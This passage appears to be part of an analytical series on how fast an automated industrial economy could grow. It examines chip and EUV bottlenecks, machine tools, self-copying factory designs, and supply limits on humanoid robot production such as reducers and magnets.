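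Even an unrealistically high recovery fraction brings the doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most. Most existing capital is used to produce what people consume, and the fixed-consumption rule keeps it in that use. Most of the surplus is housing, which contains little that is useful for building factories. Binder also finds a negligible effect from letting households postpone buying durable goods, somewhat as they did in wartime when car plants switched to making weapons.

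The recovery fraction probably matters even less for chipmaking, because the scarce items in a new fab are lithography machines and other process equipment, which nobody can build from the contents of office blocks.

### Would chips hold everything back?

One reader who commented on Part 1 had expected leading-edge chips to be the main limit on doubling physical capital, and thought doubling their production every year with current technology might be tricky. The reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. The dispute was over which sector would limit the speed of growth, and how far money could raise that limit.

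Binder, replying as djbinder, distinguished between how fast an economy could grow from today's starting point and how fast it could grow once its factories suited rapid growth. Part 1 was about the second question. Binder argued there that chips are too small a share of physical capital to be the bottleneck, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that a larger chip sector can make up for long lead times.

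The point about size holds if chips only become more expensive, but not if the quantity of chips cannot rise. Robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix and data centers 0.5%, so the economy could pay much more for chips and still grow quickly. But Binder's equations assume that every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so lacking 1% of its inputs stops a plant as completely as lacking half of them. The reader made a similar objection, replying that the outcome depends on whether huge spending can quickly expand a very complex sector with long lead times, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck only after the fourth doubling.

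The number of chips needed at the start depends on how much computing each robot needs. Part 1 assumes that an AI doing a person's work needs about as much as a human brain, which it puts at one quadrillion operations per second. A server with eight AI accelerators could then run about 30 robots around the clock, and 20 million robots would need about 5.3 million accelerators. Binder conceded in the same reply that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, but he did not expect that to last because the cost of running AI keeps falling. If each robot needed 1,000 times as much computing, the same 20 million would need about 5.3 billion accelerators. The argument that chips are a small share of capital therefore depends on the estimate for the brain, which is uncertain across four orders of magnitude.

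Expanding a sector to make up for its long lead times is harder at the start than during steady growth. Suppose demand for leading-edge chips doubles every year and a fab takes three years to build. After three years demand is eight times today's, so the fabs that open then must add seven times today's capacity. If capacity now grows by 14% a year, three years of ordinary growth would add about half of today's capacity, so chipmakers would need roughly fifteen times as much new equipment as they would normally install in that time. Building more fabs at once makes up for slow construction only if the makers of chipmaking equipment can expand fifteenfold first, and they have lead times of their own.

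### Leading-edge chips as a separate sector

Another reader asked Binder to distinguish leading-edge chips from chips in general. The reader thought EUV lithography might be hard to scale up quickly, while production of older chips could grow fast. Binder had already said that a chip bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector" and that this should be easy to fix.

The later parts of the series do not fix this problem. Part 3 gives advanced chips their own production delays, but it calculates steady growth, so it cannot show when leading-edge capacity would first double. Part 4 leaves that question open. Forethought's summary of the topics in Moorhouse's July 2026 interview with Binder includes raw materials and the thermodynamic limits to growth, but not chips.

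The gap affects the transition model most, because its sectors are the broadest. The 71-sector tables put leading-edge chips in one electronics sector with computers, phones and measuring instruments. Chipmaking equipment is in the machinery sector, along with tractors and air conditioners. When machinery doubles within months in Binder's results, EUV machines double with it, though the data contain no evidence that ASML and its suppliers could expand that fast. Staffing plants around the clock, which saves nearly two years in the model, would also do little for leading-edge fabs, since they already run day and night.

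The fixed-trade rule has much the same effect as the closed economy in Part 1. The planner cannot import more EUV machines than the United States does now, so in the model, American machinery makers supply the rest. In reality, these companies would first have to learn to make EUV machines, which is a research problem as well as an industrial one.

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by a fab engineer, estimates the growth of leading-edge production alone. It forecasts that advanced AI would raise growth from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%, shortening the doubling time from 5.3 years to between 4.1 and 4.5. The AI in that forecast does all digital office work at ten times human speed, while in Binder's model robots can also do all the physical work. This difference explains much of the gap between their results. The engineer's forecast applies mainly to the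 years before robots can build fabs and polish mirrors, and Binder's model to the years after.

Combining the two gives a rough estimate of when slow chip production would start to limit growth. In Binder's fastest case, energy output grows eightfold in 4.9 years. At 18.2% a year, leading-edge chip output would grow 2.3-fold in that time, so each new chip would have to support about 3.5 times as much industry as one does now. Designers might manage this for a while by improving chips, moving simpler tasks to older chips and diverting supply from phones and laptops. After two more doublings of the economy, each new chip would have to support more than ten times as much industry as now, so the reader's guess that chips would limit growth at around the fourth doubling seems reasonable if robots do little to speed up fab construction.

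Chipmakers decide how fast to expand with past slumps in mind, so current expansion rates do not show how fast the sector could grow. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has encouraged TSMC to double its leading-edge capacity over the next decade, or only about 7% a year. It also quotes Elon Musk complaining that chipmakers have a "maximum rate" at which they are comfortable expanding. A planner, or a buyer willing to bear the risk of a slump, could presumably push them well beyond that rate, though how far depends on the equipment makers.

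Answering this with Binder's method would require splitting electronics into leading-edge chips, older chips and everything else, and separating chipmaking equipment from machinery. The model would then need each new sector's current capacity, construction lag and a realistic limit on its early growth. The hardest input to estimate would be how well robots and the computers that control them could work with older chips. If they could easily use older chips, a shortage of EUV machines would slow the growth of AI more than the growth of factories. Otherwise, Binder's estimate of four years to the first doubling might still hold, but later doublings would slow toward the pace at which the world can add leading-edge fabs.

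## Machine tools and designs for factories that copy themselves

Equipment makers could not raise output fifteenfold without more machine tools to cut their parts. The Japanese trade calls these tools "mother machines" because they make parts for so many other machines. Most manufacturers have to buy machine tools before they can make anything (徳田, 2026, *＜5分でわかる工作機械トレンド＞9月は過去最高の受注額､｢年間2兆円達成｣に王手も浮上する｢AI過剰投資｣の懸念*). A shortage therefore slows industries that want to expand, as American planners found when the country armed for the Second World War.

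A single robot part can need several of these machines. Some robot limbs contain a planetary roller screw, which turns a motor's rotation into a straight push. EMAG's *High-precision Machining of Internal Threads in Nuts and Shafts*, a machine builder's guide, lists the steps for making the screw's nut. A lathe shapes each end of a steel blank in turn, a furnace hardens the steel, and other machines then turn and grind the outside and bore the inside. Hardening slightly distorts the part, so its final accuracy depends on the machines used afterwards.

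### A small industry with full order books

China made about €30 billion of machine tools in 2025, or 37% of world output, according to *German machine tool industry leveling off* (2026) by VDW, the German machine tool builders' association. Germany made 12%, Japan 10%, the United States 9% and Italy 7%. These figures imply a world total of about €80 billion, roughly what chipmakers now spend on equipment in half a year. The United States bought €11.1 billion of machine tools and made about €7 billion, which fits Sun's finding that it imports about half of what it uses.

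Output by value does not show who can make the most demanding components. Chinese machine tool builders buy their control systems mainly from the Japanese companies Fanuc and Mitsubishi, and those systems have been in short supply since April 2026, according to the brokerage Zhongtai Securities, quoted in October by the Chinese financial site CFi. Zhongtai did not expect the shortage to end soon and saw an opportunity for Chinese suppliers.

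Japanese machine tool builders took ¥223.2 billion of orders in September 2026, 60% more than a year earlier and the most since records began in 1988, according to 徳田. Data centers, chipmaking equipment and aerospace have replaced cars as the main source of growth, and parts shortages are lengthening delivery times. October orders were still 42.5% higher than a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%* (2026). Quality Magazine's *US Machinery Orders Outstripping Shipments. What Happens Next?* (2026) also reported longer lead times and growing backlogs in the wider US machinery market.

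These figures allow a rough estimate of how fast the average queue could grow, though they don't give the wait for a high-precision grinder or a machining center (a computer-controlled cutting machine that changes its own tools). According to the trade publication Seisanzai Japan, Japanese builders took about ¥1.6 trillion of orders in 2025, or ¥133 billion a month, and their backlog fell, so they must have been filling orders at least that fast. If they kept to that pace while orders stayed at September's level, the queue would grow by two-thirds of a month's work each month, or eight months' work in a year. Builders can raise output, but Japan's rose by only 9% in 2025. The wait for the most capable machines may grow faster than average, since orders for machining centers with five or more axes, which can cut a part from many angles, rose 28% that year.

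### Making parts more accurate than the machine

Machine tools don't have to become less accurate with each generation, because machinists measure their work and correct it. This answers, at least for accuracy, an objection to self-copying machines that *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes, which is that a machine can only build machines simpler than itself.

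An inaccurate lathe can still make accurate parts if it makes the same error every time. Suppose it cuts every shaft 0.020 mm too thick. The machinist measures a shaft with a gauge accurate to 0.001 mm and moves the cutting tool 0.010 mm closer to the center. The next shaft will be off only by the gauge's error plus the lathe's variation from one cut to the next. Builders correct a machine's movements similarly, by measuring its errors along each axis and programming the controller to compensate.

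Measurement needs a standard, and craftsmen can make one without already having a better one. To make a flat plate, they take three rough plates, rub them together in pairs and scrape away the high spots. Two plates can fit perfectly if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three cannot. If a, b and c are the heights of the three surfaces at matching points, a perfect fit between each pair requires

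a + b = 0, b + c = 0, a + c = 0

and the only solution is that all three are zero. (Turning the plates between passes removes any twist they share.) Makers of EUV mirrors also rely on repeated measurement and correction when they polish.

Correction cannot remove random errors, such as those from vibration or a drifting room temperature, so the most accurate machines still need stiff frames and controlled surroundings. Correction is also hard to automate. A commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Carl Feynman's proposal for a self-copying machine shop, described working at a company that had been trying to automate machining completely for more than a decade. Its robotic cells could run unattended for more than six hours, but operators still changed worn cutting edges once or twice a shift, then spent 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to size. A speck of dirt could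 spoil a measurement, and the resulting false correction would ruin one or two parts. Despite this, the cells were more productive than manual work, and the company made a lot of money.

That is one worker's account, but the pattern is old. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that Fanuc planned a plant where robots would make robots with 100 people supervising. The company expected output to quadruple within five years with a staff of 200, less than a tenth of the usual number. Cutting machining staff by nine-tenths has been a realistic goal for decades, but a self-copying industry also has to automate the work of the people who remain.

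### NASA's lunar factory

Machine tools can make most of their own parts, which suggests building a small factory that copies itself. Von Neumann, whose growth model appeared earlier, imagined a machine floating in a sea of spare parts. It follows instructions on a tape to pick out the pieces it needs, assembles a copy of itself and then copies the tape. The weakness of this design is that it assumes the parts are supplied ready-made. In an extreme case described by Freitas and Gilbreath, a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. A claim that a machine copies itself therefore means little unless it specifies what the machine has to be given.

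A study NASA sponsored in the summer of 1980 produced the most detailed early design. The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Mining robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, and other machines would make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the factory would make another 100 tons of its own machinery every year.

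The designers chose the 100-ton mass and the one-year replication time as starting points. Freitas and Zachary explain that 100 tons was roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and that some equipment would not work at a much smaller scale. The team then checked whether the machinery could plausibly meet the one-year schedule. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, assumes that the seed has about a million parts averaging 0.1 kg. A casting robot that made molds for 100 parts at a time would have to finish a batch every 52 minutes, or about one mold every 30 seconds. The appendix calls this feasible because most parts would be simple or have a ready-made pattern.

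If each factory worked only on its own copy, there would be 512 factories after ten years, including the setup year. Growth would be faster if every new machine immediately helped build the next copy. Freitas and Zachary calculate that output could then reach about a million tons a year within ten years.

The study's main question was closure, the share of its own inputs that the factory could make. Closure requires enough of each part, fast enough, as well as the ability to make it at all. Filling one gap can also open others, because a machine that makes a missing part contains parts of its own. Suppose the first design has 1,000 kinds of parts, and making each kind requires, on average, m new kinds. The total is then

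1,000·(1 + m + m² + …) = 1,000/(1 − m)

if m is less than 1. With m at 0.5 the factory needs 2,000 kinds of parts, and with m at 0.95 it needs 20,000. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. Industry as a whole does make all its own machines, so a complete list exists, but Freitas and Gilbreath concede that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

Earlier studies of space manufacturing had estimated that 90 to 96% closure was possible. Engineers call the remaining inputs "vitamin parts" because a system needs them in small amounts and cannot make them. Typical examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the NASA team aimed for a factory that would make all its materials and parts, including its chips, although people on Earth might still supply some of the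 control.

There is little evidence that this would work. The design's figures for the chip plant, a mass of 7 tons and a power supply of about 20 kilowatts, come from a personal communication cited in the appendix. According to the appendix, proving parts closure would require a full inventory of the seed, which would take tens of thousands of hours to compile. Its case for closure is instead that the factory could make every general class of part, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes. This argument is reasonable for bolts but weaker for bearings, because the factory might make bearings that are too inaccurate for a machine tool.

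The study estimated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to supply its own materials. Getting more than 90% of the mass it needed would take only 2 to 14 kg of soil for each kilogram of product. Getting all of it would take 45 kg for a factory built from just 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 kg for one that used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% might be cheaper. An industry on Earth has better ores and existing suppliers, so for years it would have even less reason to make its last few inputs itself.

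### Autofac

Feynman's proposed Autofac is designed to use imported supplies. It would be a metal box one meter on each side, containing a small two-armed robot, a milling machine, a lathe, a grinder, an oven and other metalworking tools at about a fifth of normal size. An AI in a distant data center would run it and ask people for help when it got stuck. Given 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, the Autofac would build a 50 kg copy of itself in about five weeks.

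The estimate starts from the price of the machines in an ordinary machine shop. Feynman treats everything above the cost of the steel as labour, and concludes that a machinist would need about a year to build another shop. Tools at a fifth of the size have a fifth as far to move, so at the same speed they finish in a fifth of the time. Working day and night makes the Autofac four times faster than a person, while clumsiness makes it half as fast:

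1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year

A doubling time of 5.2 weeks would turn one Autofac into about a thousand in a year and a billion in three. A professional machinist thought the one-year figure was about right, which Feynman calls weak evidence. The other factors are guesses, and the clumsiness factor assumes a robot that can already do everything a machinist does.

Five weeks is close to the 29 days that Binder calculates for machine tools to pay back their own capital. It is much shorter than Binder's doubling time of about a year for the whole economy because the Autofac relies on others for the slower and more capital-heavy industries. Steel makes up 92% of the Autofac's inputs by weight, lubricant and cutting fluid make up 6%, and the last 2% includes grinding wheels, copper wire, insulation and all the electronics. Feynman later has groups of Autofacs build windmills and a steel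 mill, after which they would need only a "starter pack" of the other inputs. Feynman estimates that the pack would weigh about a kilogram, though the percentages imply four or five kilograms if it includes the lubricant.

One commenter objected that weight is the wrong measure, since most of the effort goes into the light, complicated inputs. Others pointed out that much of the electronics would come from Taiwan and China. Feynman agreed that these inputs are far more valuable per kilogram than steel, and expected the project to take many years. Human advice is also an input, and Feynman acknowledged that the amount each machine needs has to fall about as fast as the number of machines rises, or there won't be enough people to help.

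### What 95% closure buys

The growth of the starter packs matters more than their weight. In Feynman's three-year plan, half of the billion packs would have to arrive in the last five weeks. The same thing happens to any system that makes a fixed share of its inputs. Here is one that doubles every year and makes 95% of what it uses:

| Year | Total inputs | Made by the system | Bought outside |
|---|---|---|---|
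| 0 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 1 | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,040 | 160 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 97,280 | 5,120 |

Outside suppliers provide only 5% of the inputs, but they also have to double their deliveries every year. This is easy at first because the system is a small customer. Suppose it starts by buying 0.1% of the world's output of the parts it cannot make, and that output grows by 20% a year. The system's share then rises by a factor of 2/1.2, or 1.67, each year, and after 13.5 years it needs the entire output. In practice it would run short earlier, since other buyers want the parts too.

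Raising closure from 95% to 99% cuts outside purchases to a fifth but postpones the limit by only about three years. After that, the system can grow by only 20% a year, as in the earlier example of hand-polished mirrors. To keep doubling, it would have to cut its outside purchases per unit of output by 40% every year, from 5% to 3%, then to 1.8%.

### Why chips tend to come last

Chips are the obvious part to keep buying. They are light and cheap to ship, and a machine tool needs few of them, so a growing system saves hardly any money by making its own until it is very large.

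Making chips is also the hardest gap to fill. A small lathe can make parts for another small lathe, but a modern fab does not shrink in the same way. The NASA team allowed 7 tons for its chip plant, while one of Intel's construction projects uses 35,000 tons of structural steel before anyone installs a machine. The comparison is not quite fair, since the lunar plant only had to make 1980-style electronics for one factory. But a leading-edge fab also requires the longest list of new parts and materials, including the 100,000 components of an EUV machine, so m in the formula for parts closure is likely to be highest for chips.

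A system could make all its own parts sooner if it used older, simpler chips, which are probably good enough for motor drives and position sensors but not for the AI that directs the work. The Autofac's starter pack leaves out the data center, although a billion Autofacs would need a great deal of computing. A self-copying system might therefore make all the chips inside its machines and still have to buy the AI accelerators that control them.

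### Drexler's case against humanoids

The Autofac replaces a machinist with a two-armed robot. Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* that factories should mostly avoid general-purpose robots because they are expensive, clumsy and slow. He cites a robot hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, several times what Binder assumes for a whole robot, though the hand was not mass-produced.

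Drexler's alternative is a long chain of simple machines, each of which makes one motion. Suppose a product takes 1,000 motions and a robot needs one second for each. A thousand robots, each making whole products, would finish one product a second. Now suppose a thousand single-motion devices are each ten times as fast as a robot and cost a hundredth as much. The chain would finish ten products a second and cost as much as ten robots, so it would make 1,000 times as much per dollar. Drexler's speeds and costs are illustrative, but much of today's mass production works this way, and so does a fab, where each machine repeats a narrow task on every wafer.

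The chain's advantage over robots depends on how many products buyers want. In this example one robot could make about 31,500 products a year, so ten robots, which together cost as much as the chain, could make 315,000. If buyers want fewer than that, the robots are cheaper, even before counting the cost of designing the chain's thousand devices. Bearings, screws and small motors sell in large enough numbers to justify a chain, but lithography machines and precision grinders do not.

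Drexler accepts that assembling one-off machinery requires something like hands and eyes, but considers it the least important part of automation because factories rarely do it. That is true of a factory that runs for decades with little change, but in an industry that doubles every year, building new plants would be a large part of the work. Construction and machinery make up 37% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and general-purpose robots might do much of that work.

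Drexler thinks the main bottleneck is designing the specialized machines, and that AI can remove it by designing machines and products together so that existing tools can make both. Easier design would also weaken the case for a simple factory that copies itself. The NASA team and Feynman limited the number of different parts and tools, which raises closure but gives up the speed of specialized equipment. A commenter on Feynman's proposal argued that an AI able to manage great complexity would not need to give up that speed, and that the smallest system worth copying might be nearly as large as the world economy. Feynman replied that small systems are better because they copy themselves sooner. That holds as long as outside suppliers can keep up with orders for starter packs.

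## Supply counts: how fast robot fleets could be built

Any automated industry would have to buy its first robots from today's suppliers. Binder's model can't show whether those suppliers could make enough reducers for the robots' joints. Denain and Rivière (2026) counted the parts in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They asked how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and funding were unlimited. They assumed that ordinary engineers and factory workers would run the expansion, and mostly left out robots' help in building more robots.

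### Current output

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière put little weight on that figure, because the trend starts from very low output and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They trust the trend for quadrupeds more, since companies already use them for inspection and security. Robotic arms have been used in factories the longest, and their output is growing the slowest.

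Humanoid production has kept up its pace of growth in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch's figure for 2025. Counterpoint also counted over 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, up from about 16,000 in 2025, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

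Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a global total of 19,100, while Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives over 22,000. 廖 (2026) reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. The counters probably use different definitions of a humanoid.

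Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research or collecting training data, and 13% to manufacturing, or about 2,900 robots in six months. Forecasters who expect no sudden leap in ability predict that the industry will stay fairly small for years. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, and the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026), thinks shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s.

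### Why reducers run out first

To find which part would limit production, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each component by the number that one robot needs. The smallest result is the cap on robot production. For planetary reducers, which drive heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, the sum is

3,000,000 a year ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 robots a year

That is about 30 times the output of 2025. The other main components give these results:

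| Component | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and other tight spaces | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution position encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

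Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that a hundredfold rise in robot production would hardly strain their supply. Planetary reducers also limit quadruped production, to about 750,000 a year.

These calculations assume that humanoid makers get every reducer in the world, but makers of robotic arms need them too. On the other hand, the calculations treat a robot's mix of reducers as fixed, and designers can often swap one type for another. The robot in Epoch's parts list has 22 reducers (6 planetary, 4 cycloidal and 12 strain wave), and the world makes about 17 million of the three types combined. Even if every type worked in every joint, that would be enough for only about 770,000 robots.

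The figure for strain wave reducers, 12 million a year, may also be too high. Leaderdrive, China's largest maker, had capacity for 640,000 in 2025 and used 68% of it, according to CFi, so it made about 435,000. Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30* puts Leaderdrive's share of China's market for robot strain wave reducers at 27.5%, which implies a Chinese total of about 1.6 million. Harmonic Drive Systems, the leading Japanese maker, has capacity for 3.47 million in 2026, according to CFi, which brings the total to about 5 million. This estimate leaves out some smaller producers and doesn't account for reducers used outside robotics. If it is nearly right, though, strain wave reducers limit humanoid production to about 420,000 a year and are as scarce as the other types.

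Dexterous hands would lower the cap a great deal. The robot in the parts list has simple hands, while Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorized joints) in each hand, by Denain and Rivière's count. They think that hands of this complexity could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. Tripling would add 44 reducers. If all of these were strain wave reducers, each robot would need 56, and the sum would become

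12,000,000 ÷ 56 ≈ 214,000 robots a year

Using my lower estimate of 5 million reducers instead of Epoch's 12 million gives about 89,000. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers than other joints, and existing plants may not be able to switch to making them. Opening and cleaning chipmaking equipment might require such hands, although Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't.

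### How fast reducer makers could expand

Reducers are far easier to make than chips because makers work to tolerances of micrometers, not nanometers, and don't need cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and at least quadruple by 2030, given companies' existing expansion plans. If demand for robots surged, they think output could rise 10- to 30-fold.

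Some Chinese companies are expanding quickly. Laifual, the second-largest Chinese maker of strain wave reducers, shipped 239,500 in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to Huxiu's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026). It ran its plant at 95% of capacity and had orders for over 400,000 more. Its cost per reducer fell by 27% to 351 yuan (about $53), so the 12 in a humanoid cost Laifual roughly $630 to make. Robot buyers could easily pay several times that to get more. Another Chinese company, 纽氏达特, is raising money for a plant that would make 1.5 million planetary reducers a year, half of Epoch's estimate for the whole world.

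Leaderdrive is moving more cautiously and has delayed its plan to add capacity for a million reducers a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. Huxiu links the delay to uncertainty about what customers will want. Robot makers have not settled on a standard joint, and some, including Unitree, are starting to make their own reducers. A supplier that builds a large plant for one design could lose its customers before the plant pays for itself. A surge in demand would reduce that risk, but suppliers would still not know which reducer to make.

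Epoch's counts also cover only finished components, not the machines that make them. Reducer makers need machine tools to cut and grind gears, and Japanese machine tool builders already have record orders. To expand output 30-fold, reducer makers would first need many more gear-cutting machines, unless they can get far more from the ones they own.

### Magnets

Most robot joints have a motor with neodymium magnets, which contain rare earth metals. Epoch's published tables cover finished motors but not the magnets. A humanoid probably needs two to four kilograms of magnets. At three kilograms each, a million humanoids a year would take 3,000 tonnes, a little over 1% of the roughly 250,000 tonnes made worldwide each year. Ten million a year would take 12%, which suppliers could probably provide with a few years' notice.

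A more immediate problem is that China makes about 90% of these magnets. In April 2025 the country began requiring export licenses for several rare earths, including those that help magnets withstand heat, and for magnets that contain them. Elon Musk told investors that month that the rule had affected Optimus. Until other countries build their own refineries and magnet plants, Chinese export licenses could limit robot makers outside China more than world magnet output does.

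### Building the robot factories

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in 8 months. Denain and Rivière put the time to build a new robot factory in China at 6 to 9 months in the best case, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, they consider 2 years or more typical. Converting an existing car plant in the United States can take 6 to 10 months, so conversion saves a lot of time there but little in China.

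One estimate derives the number of factories from floor area. RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics, has 70,000 square feet and makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, with a target of 10,000. If it reached 60% of that target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a car plant's 0.1 vehicles. Making ten million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The assumed output per square foot is the weak point of the estimate, because RoboFab has so far achieved less than a tenth of it.

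Tesla is now testing how fast a car line can be converted to build robots. In early May 2026 it stopped making the Model S and Model X in Fremont, California, and used the space to build its Optimus humanoid robot. By August it was making several hundred robots a week (Lambert 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). At 300 a week, Tesla alone would make as many humanoid robots in a year as the whole world made in 2025. Managers want to make more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 and eventually about 20,000 a week.

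Reaching the full production rate will take much longer than converting the building did. Musk said in October that Tesla had installed most of a line for a million robots a year but would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) puts large-scale production about a year and a half after the last cars left the line. Lambert reports that suppliers have struggled to maintain quality at higher volumes and that the hands break easily. A factory can therefore open within Epoch's 6 to 10 months and then spend another year making a small fraction of its planned output.

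Tesla is also building a plant in Texas. Zhou (2026) reports in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* that work began at the end of March and most of the main steelwork was up by September. Tesla eventually plans to make 10 million robots a year at this one site, as many as Denain and Rivière would expect from 20 very large factories.

### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. If output then grew as fast as production did in past wartime build-ups, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate based on factories and parts is lower, because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusual luck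 and probably robots with simple hands.

These figures are production rates, and the number of robots at work depends on how output grows to reach them. If output grows exponentially at a steady rate over the three years, companies will have made about 2 to 3 million robots in the clearly achievable case and 4.5 to 7.5 million in the plausible one. The totals would be lower if production were slow in 2028.

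Binder's fastest case has 20 million robots around year 4. If Epoch's plausible range doubled once more in 2031, the total would be 12 to 22 million after four years, so Binder's figure is near the top of what the parts counts allow. Binder's fleet reaches hundreds of millions by year 8, which would take four or five more doublings.

### A billion robots from car factories

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reached a far higher number. In Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the estimate starts from the weight of the cars that the world makes each year:

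90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot × 50% = 840 million robots

The 50% allows for losses in converting car plants to a different product. Todd rounds the result to a billion a year and thinks the industry might reach that rate in under five years. A billion a year is about a hundred times the top of Epoch's plausible range.

Much of the gap comes from how many robots a factory is assumed to be able to build in place of each car. Todd estimates about nine, based on weight. Denain and Rivière estimate slightly less than one, based on floor area, so they calculate that converting every car plant in the world would yield only about 80 million robots a year. Tesla's plan for Fremont is closer to Todd's ratio, since the company wants to build a million robots a year in space that had capacity for about 100,000 cars. If Tesla succeeds, Denain and Rivière's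 ratio will look much too low.

Todd also allows two more years than Epoch does. If output doubled in both years, Epoch's 5 to 10 million would become 20 to 40 million.

Parts are the bigger obstacle. Building a billion robots a year with 22 reducers each would take 22 billion reducers, about 1,300 times what the world makes, and the presses and paint shops in a car plant can't make them. At about 3 kg per robot, it would also take about 3 million tonnes of magnets, 12 times current output. An electric car weighs nearly 20 times as much as a robot but uses only one or two kilograms of magnets, so weight is a poor guide to how many robots a car industry could make.

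Todd offers the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate and warns that a part such as a sensor could become the bottleneck. Without car factories, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years at one doubling a year. Timothy B. Lee similarly told Cotra that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones, which would cut the 17 years to between two and nine. If people run the industry, making a billion robots a year within five years looks unrealistic, even if the car plants could assemble that many.

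### How many robots fab building needs

Chipmakers could start building fabs before there are a billion robots. Intel puts the construction workforce at 6,000 people per fab, which is three times the figure Denain and Rivière give for a Tesla Gigafactory but still small compared with the fleets above.

Chipmakers spend about $160 billion a year on equipment at the latest quarterly rate. If equipment makes up four-fifths of the cost of a $10 billion fab, this spending could equip 20 fabs a year. If each fab takes four years to build, about 80 would be under construction at once. Doubling leading-edge output every year would take roughly 15 times as much new equipment as usual, so the table also shows a build-up 15 times larger. The last column uses Binder's assumption that one robot does the work of four full-time employees.

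| Work | People | Robots, if each replaces one person | Robots, if each replaces four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building one fab | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Building 80 fabs at once | 480,000 | 480,000 | 120,000 |
| Building 1,200 fabs at once | 7.2 million | 7.2 million | 1.8 million |
| All physical work, assuming 2 billion workers | 2 billion | 2 billion | 500 million |

Robots for 80 fabs would take about a year to build at the maximum rate today's reducer supply allows, even if each robot replaced only one person. The 1,200 fabs would need most of the robots in Epoch's plausible case, or fewer than the 2 to 3 million in its clearly achievable case if each robot did four people's work. Either way, that is well under 1% of the robots the whole economy could use. Chipmakers could probably outbid most other buyers, so once robots can do the work, a shortage of them is unlikely to delay fab construction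 for long.

These figures cover construction only. Doing without people at every level of the chain would take a much larger fleet.

### When robots building robots would matter

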